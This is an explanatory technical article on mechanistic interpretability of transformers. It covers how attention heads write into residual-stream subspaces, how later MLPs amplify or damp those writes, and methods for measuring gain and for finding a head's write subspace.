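# How attention heads write into a subspace that later MLPs amplify, and how to analyse the path

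## Attention heads, MLPs and the path between them

A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and scores every entry in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Inside the model, attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single place. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its output from its weights and internal values. In one pattern they study, a head copies information from an earlier word into a small part of the vector at a later word, and MLPs in later layers can turn that small addition into a large effect.

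### The residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then keeps one running vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or Llama, the vector at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones.

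Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the whole computation into a sum. At position i, after L layers, with a for the combined output of a layer's heads and m for the output of its MLP:

```
x_i(L) = x_i(0) + Σ_ℓ [ a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ) ]
```

Each term in the sum is a write. The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another because every later component computes its write from a vector that already contains the earlier writes. Removing one head's write therefore changes many of the later terms, which causes much of the difficulty in analysing a relay.

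What a component writes to the residual stream stays there until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these may delete what other layers have written. They also point out that the stream has no preferred axes, because rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, so analysts work with directions and subspaces instead. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP typically has four neurons for every stream dimension, so by layer 25 a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

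### What a head writes

For a destination position i, a head multiplies the vector there by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position j up to i by W_K to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and passes the results through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. These are the attention weights A_ij. The head's write at i is then

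```
h_i = Σ_(j ≤ i) A_ij W_O W_V x_j
```

where W_V squeezes the source vector down to the head's own small dimension and W_O expands it again to the width of the stream. (Bias terms drop out of all the formulas in this section except the plain MLP's.)

The formula has two parts that can be analysed separately. The query and key matrices, together called the QK circuit, determine how much each source contributes. The product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what a source contributes if the head attends to it. To show how separate the two are, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and forcing the model to use them in the second. In the second run each head is a linear map of its source vectors, so doubling a source vector doubles what the head writes from it, and splitting the vector into two parts splits that write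 into two matching parts. An analyst can therefore tell which piece of a source vector produced which piece of a write. However, real attention weights change when the vectors change, so freezing them leaves out any effect that a change at the source has by shifting where the head attends.

The OV circuit also has limited rank. The 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of open models for research, has a stream of 2,560 dimensions and 32 heads per layer, and the usual equal division gives each head 80 dimensions. W_O W_V is a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, but its rank is at most 80 because everything that goes through it passes through 80 numbers. Whatever the text, that head's writes all lie in the same 80-dimensional subspace, which has a thirty-second of the stream's dimensions. In practice a head may use a few of those directions far more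 strongly than the rest, and the singular vectors of the matrix identify them. Grouped-query attention, a variant used in Llama 3, lets several heads share key and value matrices, but each head keeps its own W_O, so the formula still holds.

### What an MLP does with a vector

In its plain form an MLP is two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

```
MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out
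```

A neuron consists of one row of W_in and the matching column of W_out. It takes the dot product of its row with the incoming vector, adds a bias, applies σ, and writes its column scaled by the result. In older models σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. Because of σ, the effect of a head's write on the MLP's output depends on how close each neuron already is to switching on. Without σ, W_in and W_out would multiply into a single matrix, and the write would have the same effect whatever else the vector contained.

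The formula uses only one position's vector, and the model applies the same function to each position separately. An MLP can therefore respond to an earlier token only after an attention head has brought information about that token to the current position.

Most recent models use a gated form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several, of which SwiGLU became the common choice:

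```
MLP(x) = W_down [ Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]
Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)
```

The symbol ⊙ means neuron-by-neuron multiplication. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to offset the extra matrix's parameters, and still got a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

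The gate complicates tracing a head's write because the write enters each neuron twice. It can open the gate, change the linear value that the gate multiplies, or do both. If it does both, the response can grow faster than the write. A gate counts as closed when its input is zero or negative, although Swish still lets through a small negative factor for negative inputs, never below about −0.28. A gated neuron can also push either way along its output direction, because the value from W_up may have either sign, whereas a ReLU neuron can push only one way.

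### Normalisation, logits and the logit lens

Heads and MLPs read the residual stream through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues show that an analyst can fold everything except the division into the next matrix. The divisor is a single number at each position that depends on the entire vector. A write of a given length therefore contributes less to the normalised vector when the residual vector is long, and a very large write reduces the contribution of every other write. This also complicates comparisons between paths that run through different layers, because each layer has its own scale.

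After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives the logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each write's direct contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the write with that token's row of W_U, up to the normalisation scale, which all writes share.

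An analyst can also apply the unembedding earlier, to the residual stream at a middle layer or to one component's write. Applying it to the stream is called the logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist introduced to watch a prediction form layer by layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used such projections in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* and warned that they only approximate what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. Projections can also mislead when a head writes an intermediate signal that MLPs have yet to convert. The unembedding may map that signal to unrelated tokens, making a head that the answer depends on look like noise.

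### One piece of information, from source to logit

For a standard layer the two stages fit into two lines, with one sum over heads h and another over sources j:

```
y_i = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h W_O^h W_V^h x_j
x_i(next) = y_i + MLP(norm(y_i))
```

In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms. Suppose such a head processes "The keys on the table", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". The figures below are invented and leave out normalisation.

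The vector at "keys" has 5 units along a direction that marks plural nouns. The head's OV circuit turns each unit into 0.2 units of another direction, r, inside its write subspace. The head gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.6 from "table", so it writes 0.6 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.6 units of r at "table". One route from there to the output is direct, and if each unit of r favours "are" over "is" by 0.5 logits, the write favours "are" by 0.3 logits along that route.

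If a ReLU neuron in the MLP at "table" has an input weight of 3 along r, the write adds 1.8 to its input. When the rest of the vector contributes −1, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.8. If its output column shifts the logits towards "are" by 2 per unit, this route adds 1.6 logits, over five times the direct effect. When the rest of the vector contributes −4, the neuron stays off and the same write has no effect through it. A real MLP has thousands of neurons responding at once, some shifting the logits towards "are" and some away from it. A neuron's output column need not point along r, so a large effect on the logits does not by itself show amplification in the strict sense, which concerns what the MLP adds along r.

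The path from a head to an MLP's neurons is matrix multiplication up to the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues derive it for a one-layer model. Each row of the product W_in W_O W_V corresponds to one neuron and gives how strongly any source vector excites that neuron if the head attends to it. W_U W_out then gives each neuron's effect on each logit. In a deeper model, this second product gives the full effect only for the last MLP, because an earlier MLP's output also feeds later heads and MLPs.

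### Which MLPs come after the head

Whether the MLP in a head's own layer can respond to that head depends on the architecture. In a sequential block, the standard design, the heads add their writes first and the MLP reads the updated vector, as in the two lines above. In a parallel block both read the same incoming vector, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formula for it:

```
x(next) = x + Attn(LN1(x)) + MLP(LN2(x))
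```

Models use the parallel design for speed. The same paper cites a 15% gain in training throughput from an earlier codebase. GPT-J and PaLM use it too, and Biderman and colleagues chose it for every size of Pythia.

A head in layer 5 of a Pythia model can thus affect the MLPs in layer 6 and later, but not the MLP in layer 5. Someone who patches the head and finds no response in MLP 5 has learned nothing about the relay, because the architecture rules out a response there. Heads in the last layer of a parallel model have no MLP after them. The "Fact Finding" posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team point out that the first MLP in Pythia reads only the token's own embedding, so it works as a second embedding table.

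### Where the two-stage picture came from

The QK and OV circuits come from work that mostly left MLPs out. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models of at most two layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers", and they called the omission a major weakness. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could address less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLPs. For the MLP stage, they gave the algebra up to the neuron's input but acknowledged that they could not interpret most neurons. Later work examined how heads and MLPs connect. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for instance, pairs attention heads with MLP neurons of known function, arguing that copying circuits explain a prediction only when the next word already appears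 in the text.

Research on factual recall has mostly emphasised the reverse order, in which MLPs act first and a head acts afterwards. Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and measured what share of the top fifty tokens under the unembedding at the subject's last token were related to the subject. In GPT-2, zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Attention in the upper layers then carried the answer to the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of queries, some attention layer's write there had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. In Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind traced how the model recalls which sport an athlete plays. MLPs 2 to 6 look up the sport at the last token of the name, and head 20 of layer 16 mainly reads it off.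 A classifier built only from that head's OV circuit and the unembedding named the right sport for 98% of the athletes. This circuit begins with attention, however, because a surname alone rarely identifies an athlete. Heads in layers 0 and 1 first bring the earlier name tokens to the last one, and only then can the MLPs there find the sport. MLPs also act on the answer, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that they partly serve to boost many attributes of the kind the question asks for.

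## What counts as amplification, and the baseline to compare it with

At "table", the invented MLP neuron raised the score of "are" by 1.6 logits, while the head's write along the direction r raised it by only 0.3 on its own. Whether this means the MLP amplified the write depends on the definition, because researchers use "amplification" for at least four claims. Evidence for one of them often doesn't support the others.

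### Four claims under one name

In the strict sense, amplification means that a head writes along a direction r and the MLP writes more r because of it. An analyst can show this by removing the head's write from the MLP's input and checking that the MLP then writes less along r. In the example, 0.6 units of r raise the neuron's output by 0.8. If the neuron's output column has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with r, the neuron adds 0.4 units of r, or 0.67 for every unit the head wrote. The neuron adds none if the column is at right angles to r.

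A neuron whose output column is at right angles to r performs conversion instead, which means it reads one direction and writes in another. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in a late layer of OLMo-7B that comes close to this. It responds when the stream encodes a prediction that an expression of place such as "here" will come next, and it writes towards "there". Its largest activation in their sample was on the words "here or". Because an MLP's output has thousands of dimensions, almost any change to its input produces some response at right angles to that change. To claim conversion, an analyst should therefore name the output direction beforehand and measure the response along it.

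People also say "amplification" when a write has a larger effect on a chosen output score through the MLPs than it has directly. Analysts test this by freezing the later MLPs' outputs and measuring how much of the effect disappears. The result depends on which score they choose and on how small the direct effect is. If each unit of r had favoured "are" by 5 logits instead of 0.5, the direct effect would have been 3 logits instead of 0.3, and the same 1.6 logits from the neuron would have been smaller than the direct effect.

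Composition is the claim that the MLP's response depends on the write and the local token's own content together, as happens when a model joins the pieces of a split word. The neuron at "table" was of this kind, since the rest of the vector decided whether it responded to the write. Let x be the stream vector that the MLP reads, m(x) the MLP's output, v the head's write and t the token's own content. The evidence for composition is then a difference of differences:

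```
[ m(x) − m(x − v) ] − [ m(x − t) − m(x − t − v) ]
```

The first bracket is the response to the write with the local content present, and the second is the response without it. If they are equal, the MLP adds its responses to the two inputs. Removing t also shortens the stream vector, which changes the normaliser's divisor and would make the brackets differ even for an MLP with no nonlinearity. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the divisor at its original value in all four runs.

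### Gain, and the co-writing to subtract from it

Gain measures growth along the written direction. With v̂ for the unit vector along v, angle brackets for the dot product and ‖v‖ for the length of v,

```
gain = ⟨ v̂ , m(x) − m(x − v) ⟩ / ‖v‖
```

where m includes the normalisation in front of the MLP. A gain of +0.5 means that the MLP adds half as much again of what the head wrote. A gain of −0.5 is damping, with the MLP writing against half of it, and at −1 the MLP cancels the write entirely. For an MLP several layers after the head, the analyst subtracts v from that MLP's input alone and leaves everything else as it was. Otherwise the measurement also includes the responses of the components in between.

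It is tempting to skip the removal and look at how far the MLP's output points along the write. But that projection is a sum of two parts:

```
⟨ v̂ , m(x) ⟩ / ‖v‖ = co-writing + gain
co-writing = ⟨ v̂ , m(x − v) ⟩ / ‖v‖
```

An MLP can write along v without responding to v. Other heads may have brought the same information to the position, or the head and the MLP may both write some component that they write at every token. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026), a preprint, measures how much an MLP writes along the previous layer's whole write, both with that write present and with it removed. In GPT-2, the MLP's output along the previous write is 0.038 of its length when the write is present and 0.179 when it is removed, so the gain is −0.141. The write reduces the MLP's output in that direction, although the positive projection alone would suggest weak amplification. The gap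 between projection and gain is larger in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight mixture-of-experts model, where the projection along the raw previous write is 0.557 and the gain is −0.113.

### The local version and the normaliser

For small changes, the MLP's Jacobian J gives the response. J is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate, and the local gain along a unit vector q is ⟨q, J q⟩. The removal gain is the average of the local gain along v̂ over the straight line from x − v to x. The two gains agree if the MLP is close to linear along that line. The local gain makes it easy to compare many directions because each gets the same small step. Dam and Gopalakrishnan used steps of 2% of the stream's length.

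Many current models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies by learned weights w. For a gated MLP behind an RMSNorm, in a stream of n dimensions,

```
J = (√n / ‖x‖) Σ_k o_k [ φ(t_k) (w ⊙ u_k) + φ′(t_k) (u_k · z) (w ⊙ g_k) ]ᵀ P
```

Here neuron k has linear input weight u_k, gate weight g_k and output weight o_k. The normalised vector is z, the gate input is t_k = g_k · z, and φ is Swish (or GELU in some models). The first term in the brackets is the write's effect through the linear input, scaled by how far the gate is open, and the second is its effect through the change in the gate.

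The matrix P removes the part of a change that lies along x. If x grows by 10%, the divisor also grows by 10% and z stays the same, so the MLP's output does not change. A head's write is part of x and usually overlaps with it. If the write is 3 units long and at right angles to the rest of the stream, which is 4 units long, 36% of the write's squared length lies along x. A random direction in thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with x. An analyst who compares the write with a random direction without projecting out the part along x will find a weaker response to the write for purely geometric reasons.

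Removing a whole write also changes the stream's length, so the normaliser rescales everything else. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed only the part of each write perpendicular to the stream, the damping in the gated models fell to between 0.81 and 0.99 of its value when they removed the whole write. The difference doesn't change their conclusions, but it is large enough that anyone reporting a gain should say whether they removed the whole write or only the perpendicular part.

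### One neuron with an open and a closed gate

This example uses a single SwiGLU neuron without normalisation. Its linear input weight u has length 1, and its output weight is half of u. The head writes one unit of u, so the neuron's linear input is 1 with the write and 0 without it. The gate weight is at right angles to u, so the write doesn't change the gate input t. With the write, the neuron writes half of Swish(t) along u.

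At t = 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the gain is about +0.88. At t = −1.28, near its minimum, Swish gives −0.28 and the gain is about −0.14. The same neuron with the same write therefore amplifies in one context and damps in another. With a ReLU gate, the gain at t = −1.28 would be zero.

Suppose the gate weight also has a component along u. A write of s units then gives a linear input of s and a gate input of −1 + 3s, where the −1 comes from the rest of the vector.

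| Write s | Gate input | Response along u | Gain by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.016 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In nonlinear amplification, the gain rises with the size of the write. Halving the write from 1 to 0.5 cuts the response by a factor of eleven, from 0.88 to about 0.08, whereas a linear MLP would have cut it to 0.44. Below s = 1/3, the gate is closed and the neuron damps the write. At s = 1, the local gain is about 2.5, almost three times the removal gain, because a slightly larger write both raises the linear input and opens the gate further. The gain also depends on the local token, which makes this a case of composition. If that token contributed −4 to the gate instead of −1, a full unit of write would meet a gate input of −1 and the removal gain would be about −0.13.

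An analyst can test for nonlinear amplification in a real MLP by scaling the write and checking whether the response changes linearly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan scaled whole-layer writes to 0.5 and 1.5 times their size. The MLP's response along the write typically deviated from a straight line by about 13% of the damping, and by at most 22% in any model. So the sum over neurons is much closer to linear than a neuron like this one. Anyone who claims that a small write causes a disproportionate response needs to show the response curve for that write.

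### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they read

The example neuron's output weight points the same way as its input weight. Gerstner and Schütze looked for such alignments in the weights of twelve gated models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma-2-9B. They counted two weight vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 and as opposed if it was below −0.5, which gives six classes. The sign of the cosine between gate and output weights doesn't affect the class, because flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged.

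| Input weight relative to output weight | Gate weight along the output line | Gate weight not along it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Neither | proportional change | orthogonal output |

When its gate is open, an enrichment neuron adds to the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron subtracts from it. The conditional kinds do the same, but their gates respond to a different direction from the one their linear input reads. If a head writes the gate's direction and the local token supplies the linear input's, the neuron combines the two. Orthogonal-output neurons convert what they read into a new direction, orthogonal to the ones they read.

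In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. All twelve models had many of them in the early-middle layers and shifted towards depletion in the last few layers. Few neurons fit their class perfectly, and even in the large enrichment cluster the cosine between input and output weights stays clearly below 1. An enriching neuron therefore adds more of what it read and also something related, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland".

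An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it reads only while its gate is open, so the early-middle layers may amplify less of what heads write there than these counts suggest. When the gate input is slightly negative, an enrichment neuron subtracts a little of that direction, as in the one-neuron example, and a depletion neuron adds a little. Gerstner and Schütze found a depletion neuron for the word "again" in OLMo-7B that does this. On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is weakly negative and the neuron reinforces "again". They chose their examples from the last layers because those neurons were easy to interpret, so the examples show that the reversal occurs but are weak evidence of how common it is.

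Later work uses a simpler split. A neuron is strengthening if the dot product of its input and output weights, adjusted for the normaliser's learned weights, is positive, and weakening otherwise. Dam and Gopalakrishnan take these terms from *Weakening Neurons* by Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2026), which they also cite for the finding that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. The simpler split includes weakly aligned neurons, and between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the layers they studied were strengthening.

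### The dispute over layers that cancel each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). If MLPs mostly amplified what earlier components wrote, these outputs should tend to point the same way. The cosine between neighbouring layers' total writes (attention plus MLP), averaged over about 100,000 tokens, was around −0.2 in those five families. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and GPT-2 and the Phi models lacked the effect. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training but did by 21%. The MLPs did most of the opposing, and they opposed both the preceding attention output and the preceding MLP output.

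Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer was reacting to the previous one by scaling the previous layer's write in the next layer's input from zero to double. The next layer's opposition to the write grew roughly linearly with the scale. With the write at zero, the next layer's output pointed in the direction of the missing write, most strongly in earlier layers. They connected this with self-repair, in which later components make up for a removed one. It can also be read as the attention and co-writing that remain once the damping is gone.

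They then symmetrised the Jacobian of the whole next layer. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the local gain along that direction. For each of fifty layer-and-token pairs that cancelled, they took the fifty eigenvectors carrying most of the previous write. The eigenvalues clustered near −1, where the layer removes what it reads, and near +0.5, where it reinforces what it reads. Uniform shrinking would not give two clusters, so they concluded that the next layer corrects some parts of the write and keeps others.

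Patrawala and colleagues interpret their result as one layer writing candidate features and the next removing the inappropriate ones, a hypothesis they say they did not test. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, using context supplied by attention, might remove the first two. If the hypothesis is right, an analyst can interpret an MLP's damping of a head's write as the model rejecting that content as wrong, and a lack of damping as, in effect, selection.

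Dam and Gopalakrishnan asked whether the next layer responds to the content of the previous write. They split the next layer's output along that write into attention, co-writing and damping. They did this in sixteen models: ten gated ones, two versions of Llama-2-7B converted to ReLU gates, and four without gates. They used sixteen documents of 192 tokens and averaged over layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way up. They left out the five largest stream dimensions and each layer's average write, since components shared by all tokens can determine the sign of a cosine. The table gives all figures as fractions of the previous write's length and shows damping as negative gain.

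| Model | Attention | Co-writing | Gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | −0.497 | −0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | −0.276 | −0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | −0.177 | −0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 0.005 | 0.190 | −0.118 | 0.076 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B (ReLU gates) | 0.011 | 0.071 | 0.006 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-160m (no gate) | 0.036 | 0.160 | −0.361 | −0.165 |
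| GPT-2 (no gate) | 0.140 | 0.179 | −0.141 | 0.178 |
| OPT-1.3B (no gate) | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.025 | 0.251 |

Neighbouring layers cancel where damping exceeds the other two parts, attention and co-writing. The average gain was no higher than 0.025 in any of the sixteen models. The MLPs in GPT-2 and OLMoE are damping, but the layers still reinforce one another because attention and co-writing outweigh the damping. Over OLMo-1B's training, damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304 while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175, and the layers began to cancel when damping exceeded co-writing.

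The damping also occurred along random directions, where a gated MLP writes back, on average, 15% to 46% of the direction's size with the opposite sign. The effect varies widely between directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan say in their introduction that the MLP amplifies a fifth to a third of directions, while the eigenvalues in their appendix give 22% to 38%. At the cutoff for the most amplified 5% of directions, the local gain was between 0.33 and 0.47.

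Those percentages count eigenvectors of the MLP's Jacobian, but a random direction mixes thousands of eigenvectors, so its gain is close to their average. If the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the stream has 2,048 dimensions, the gains of random directions have a standard deviation of only about 0.016. So an MLP with an average gain of −0.3 amplifies many directions, but a randomly drawn direction would practically never be one of them.

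### Closed gates as the cause

The Jacobian formula shows where the contraction comes from. Averaged over directions, a neuron's contribution through its linear input has the same sign as φ(t_k) times the alignment of its input and output weights. For a strengthening neuron with a closed gate, the alignment is positive and φ is slightly negative, so the neuron damps. Each such neuron has very little effect, but 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, and most neurons are strengthening. In every gated model, closed strengthening neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous write. The share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons amplify the write, which offsets part of the damping. In MLPs without gates, the damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

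To change the cause directly, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative side of every gate down to zero. A control run used the same batches and left the gates alone. In the control, the damping of the previous write ended at 0.320 and the cosine between neighbouring layers at −0.170. In the altered model, the damping went to −0.002 and the cosine to +0.021. The direct contribution of closed gates had to vanish, since their output was now zero. The model could still have rebuilt the damping through its open neurons, but it had not done so after 118 million tokens with the negative side gone.

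The altered model also predicted text less well. Its loss was 2.888 nats against 2.723, a rise of 0.165, or about 18% more perplexity. Cancellation also disappeared in Llama-3.2-1B, trained the same way with a single seed, where the loss rose by 0.341 nats. This damage is unlikely to be what removed the damping, given the results of a gentler intervention. Zeroing the half of the gate activations closest to zero, most of them closed, lowered the damping to between 0.74 and 0.89 of its original value in the ten gated models. Zeroing random open activations until the loss rose by the same amount left the damping at between 0.98 and 1.02 of its original value.

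The loss cost doesn't settle whether the contraction is useful. Small models (51 million parameters) trained from scratch without the negative side had only 32% of the usual damping and no detectable loss penalty, though a small penalty could easily go undetected with only two training seeds. None of these small models showed cancellation, even with ordinary gates, so they provide no evidence about cancellation.

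### Whether the MLP singles out the previous write

For propose-and-reject, the important comparison is between the previous layer's write at a token and its write at another token, which has the right general form but the wrong content for the position. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the token's own write less, at 0.88 to 0.99 times the damping it applied to the other token's write. If the MLP were specifically rejecting what the previous layer had just proposed, it would damp the token's own write more.

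Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the eigenvalue test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Patrawala and colleagues' text and method of choosing pairs, and found the same two clusters. For the token's own write, 37% of the fifty eigenvalues were below −0.75 and 29% were above +0.25, compared with 41% and 16% for another token's write. The cluster of near-complete removal therefore does not depend on the content being the token's own. Choosing pairs by their negative cosine also selects, to a first approximation, for Jacobians that contract the write.

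This is strong evidence against reading cancellation as rejection, but the tests concern whole directions, and MLPs could still reject particular features within them. In every model tested, a token's own write had a larger share of these eigenvalues above +0.25 than another token's write did. Something in the next layer therefore depends on whether the write belongs at that position, and seems to reinforce the write more when it does. This is a more promising sign of a relay from a head to an MLP than the average damping is.

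Those measurements track what an entire layer writes. The closest Dam and Gopalakrishnan come to measuring a single head is measuring how a layer's MLP responds to the combined output of all the heads in that layer. Every gated model damped this output, with local gains between −0.16 and −0.45. One head writes into a far smaller subspace, which could lie among the amplified directions without changing the total much. The average is therefore the right starting expectation for a head, but a particular head's output could still be amplified.

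### The comparison an amplification claim needs

Zero is the wrong baseline for the gain of a gated MLP. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average gain along a random direction is about −0.46. If a head's write has a gain of −0.05 in that model, the MLP still shrinks it, but much less than it shrinks a random direction on average. The write would count as amplified only if its gain were positive.

The first baseline is a set of random directions, which should be at right angles to the stream and have the same length as the part of the write being tested, since the gain can change with size. This test is very easy to pass because the gains of random directions vary so little. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that other tokens' layer writes, which carry no content specific to the position, were damped 4% to 22% more than random directions, simply because layer writes overlap more with what neurons read. Shuffling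 a write's coordinates does not make the test stricter, because the shuffled version behaved like a random direction to within 0.4%.

The same head's write at other tokens is a stricter baseline than random directions. The analyst takes the head's output at another token of the document, or at the same position in a different document, scales it to the length of the original write, and substitutes it for the original in the MLP's input. Removing the substitute then gives the gain along it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original write has a gain of +0.10 and random directions average −0.30. If the substitutes have gains around +0.09, the MLP amplifies whatever this head writes. That would be a finding about the head's write subspace, but not evidence that the MLP responds to the particular information at this token. If the substitutes average −0.25, the MLP's response depends on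 what the head writes at this token.

A head may write nearly the same vector at every token and carry its information in a small remainder. A gain measured on the full write would then mostly describe the constant part. Subtracting the head's average write first separates the two and can change the result. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the previous layer's raw write gave a damping of 0.113, while removing the write with its shared components taken out gave −0.013. Dam and Gopalakrishnan contrast the second figure with a local damping of 0.125 and conclude that small and full-sized changes have different effects in this model. But the local damping was measured on the raw write and is close to the 0.113 from removing that write, so the shared components may explain most of the gap.

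A baseline can also come from the weights alone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how closely a component's write aligns with the weights through which a later direction reads the residual stream, and scores the result against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The score correlated with how strongly the later direction's effect depended on the write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across models. It is useful for choosing which MLPs to test, but it has no sign, so it can't distinguish a reader that strengthens the write from one that weakens it.

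The comparison must be repeated for each MLP on the path. In the gated models, MLPs two layers after a write still damped it at 0.90 to 0.95 times the rate of those one layer after. If three MLPs in a row each had a gain of −0.25 and nothing else wrote along the direction, 42% of the write would remain. A head that writes early therefore needs a later MLP that either has a gain well above average or converts the write before it fades.

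## Finding the subspace a head writes to

To measure a gain, an analyst needs a direction to measure it along. A head's whole write is often a poor choice because its constant part may dominate. An analyst can find a smaller set of directions by decomposing the head's weights, taking the principal components of its outputs on real text, or subtracting its outputs on two matched prompts. These methods can give different subspaces for the same head, so anyone who reports a write subspace should say how they found it.

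### From the weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of maps that each have one input direction and one output direction. For the OV circuit of a head with d_head dimensions,

```
W_O W_V = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ      (k = 1 … d_head)
```

Each term takes the dot product of the source vector with v_k, multiplies it by the singular value σ_k, and writes the result along u_k. So the left singular vectors u_k are the write directions, and the right singular vectors v_k are the read directions. The u_k are orthogonal and together span the head's write subspace. Software that treats token vectors as rows, such as TransformerLens, multiplies the matrices in the opposite order, which makes the right singular vectors the write directions. Someone who overlooks this will analyse the read subspace instead, and the results may not look wrong.

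QR factorisation avoids the slow decomposition of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for every head. After folding the normaliser's learned weights into W_V, the analyst factorises W_O = Q₁R₁ and W_Vᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The analyst then decomposes the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ and multiplies its singular vectors by Q₁ and Q₂. Biases can add a constant write outside the subspace. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found a rank of 65 for the 64-dimensional heads of GPT-2 small when biases were included.

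This method needs no prompts, so it covers everything the head could write, including on text the analyst didn't think to try. But σ_k only measures how strongly the head would pass on a vector along v_k. If source vectors have almost no component along v_k, the head hardly ever writes along u_k, even if σ_k is large.

### From outputs on real text

The second method records the head's write at many positions, subtracts the average, and finds the principal components, which are the directions along which the writes vary most. It works better on each source's contribution, A_ij W_O W_V x_j, than on the whole write, because one head may attend to several kinds of source for different reasons. Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that heads often attend to the first token of the text when there is nothing useful to move. Principal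 components of the whole write may then mostly describe how much attention the first token received. Splitting by source lets the analyst keep only contributions from, say, the preceding noun.

A formula connects this method to the weights. If the source vectors have covariance matrix C_x, what the head would write at full attention has covariance

```
C_write = (W_O W_V) C_x (W_O W_V)ᵀ
```

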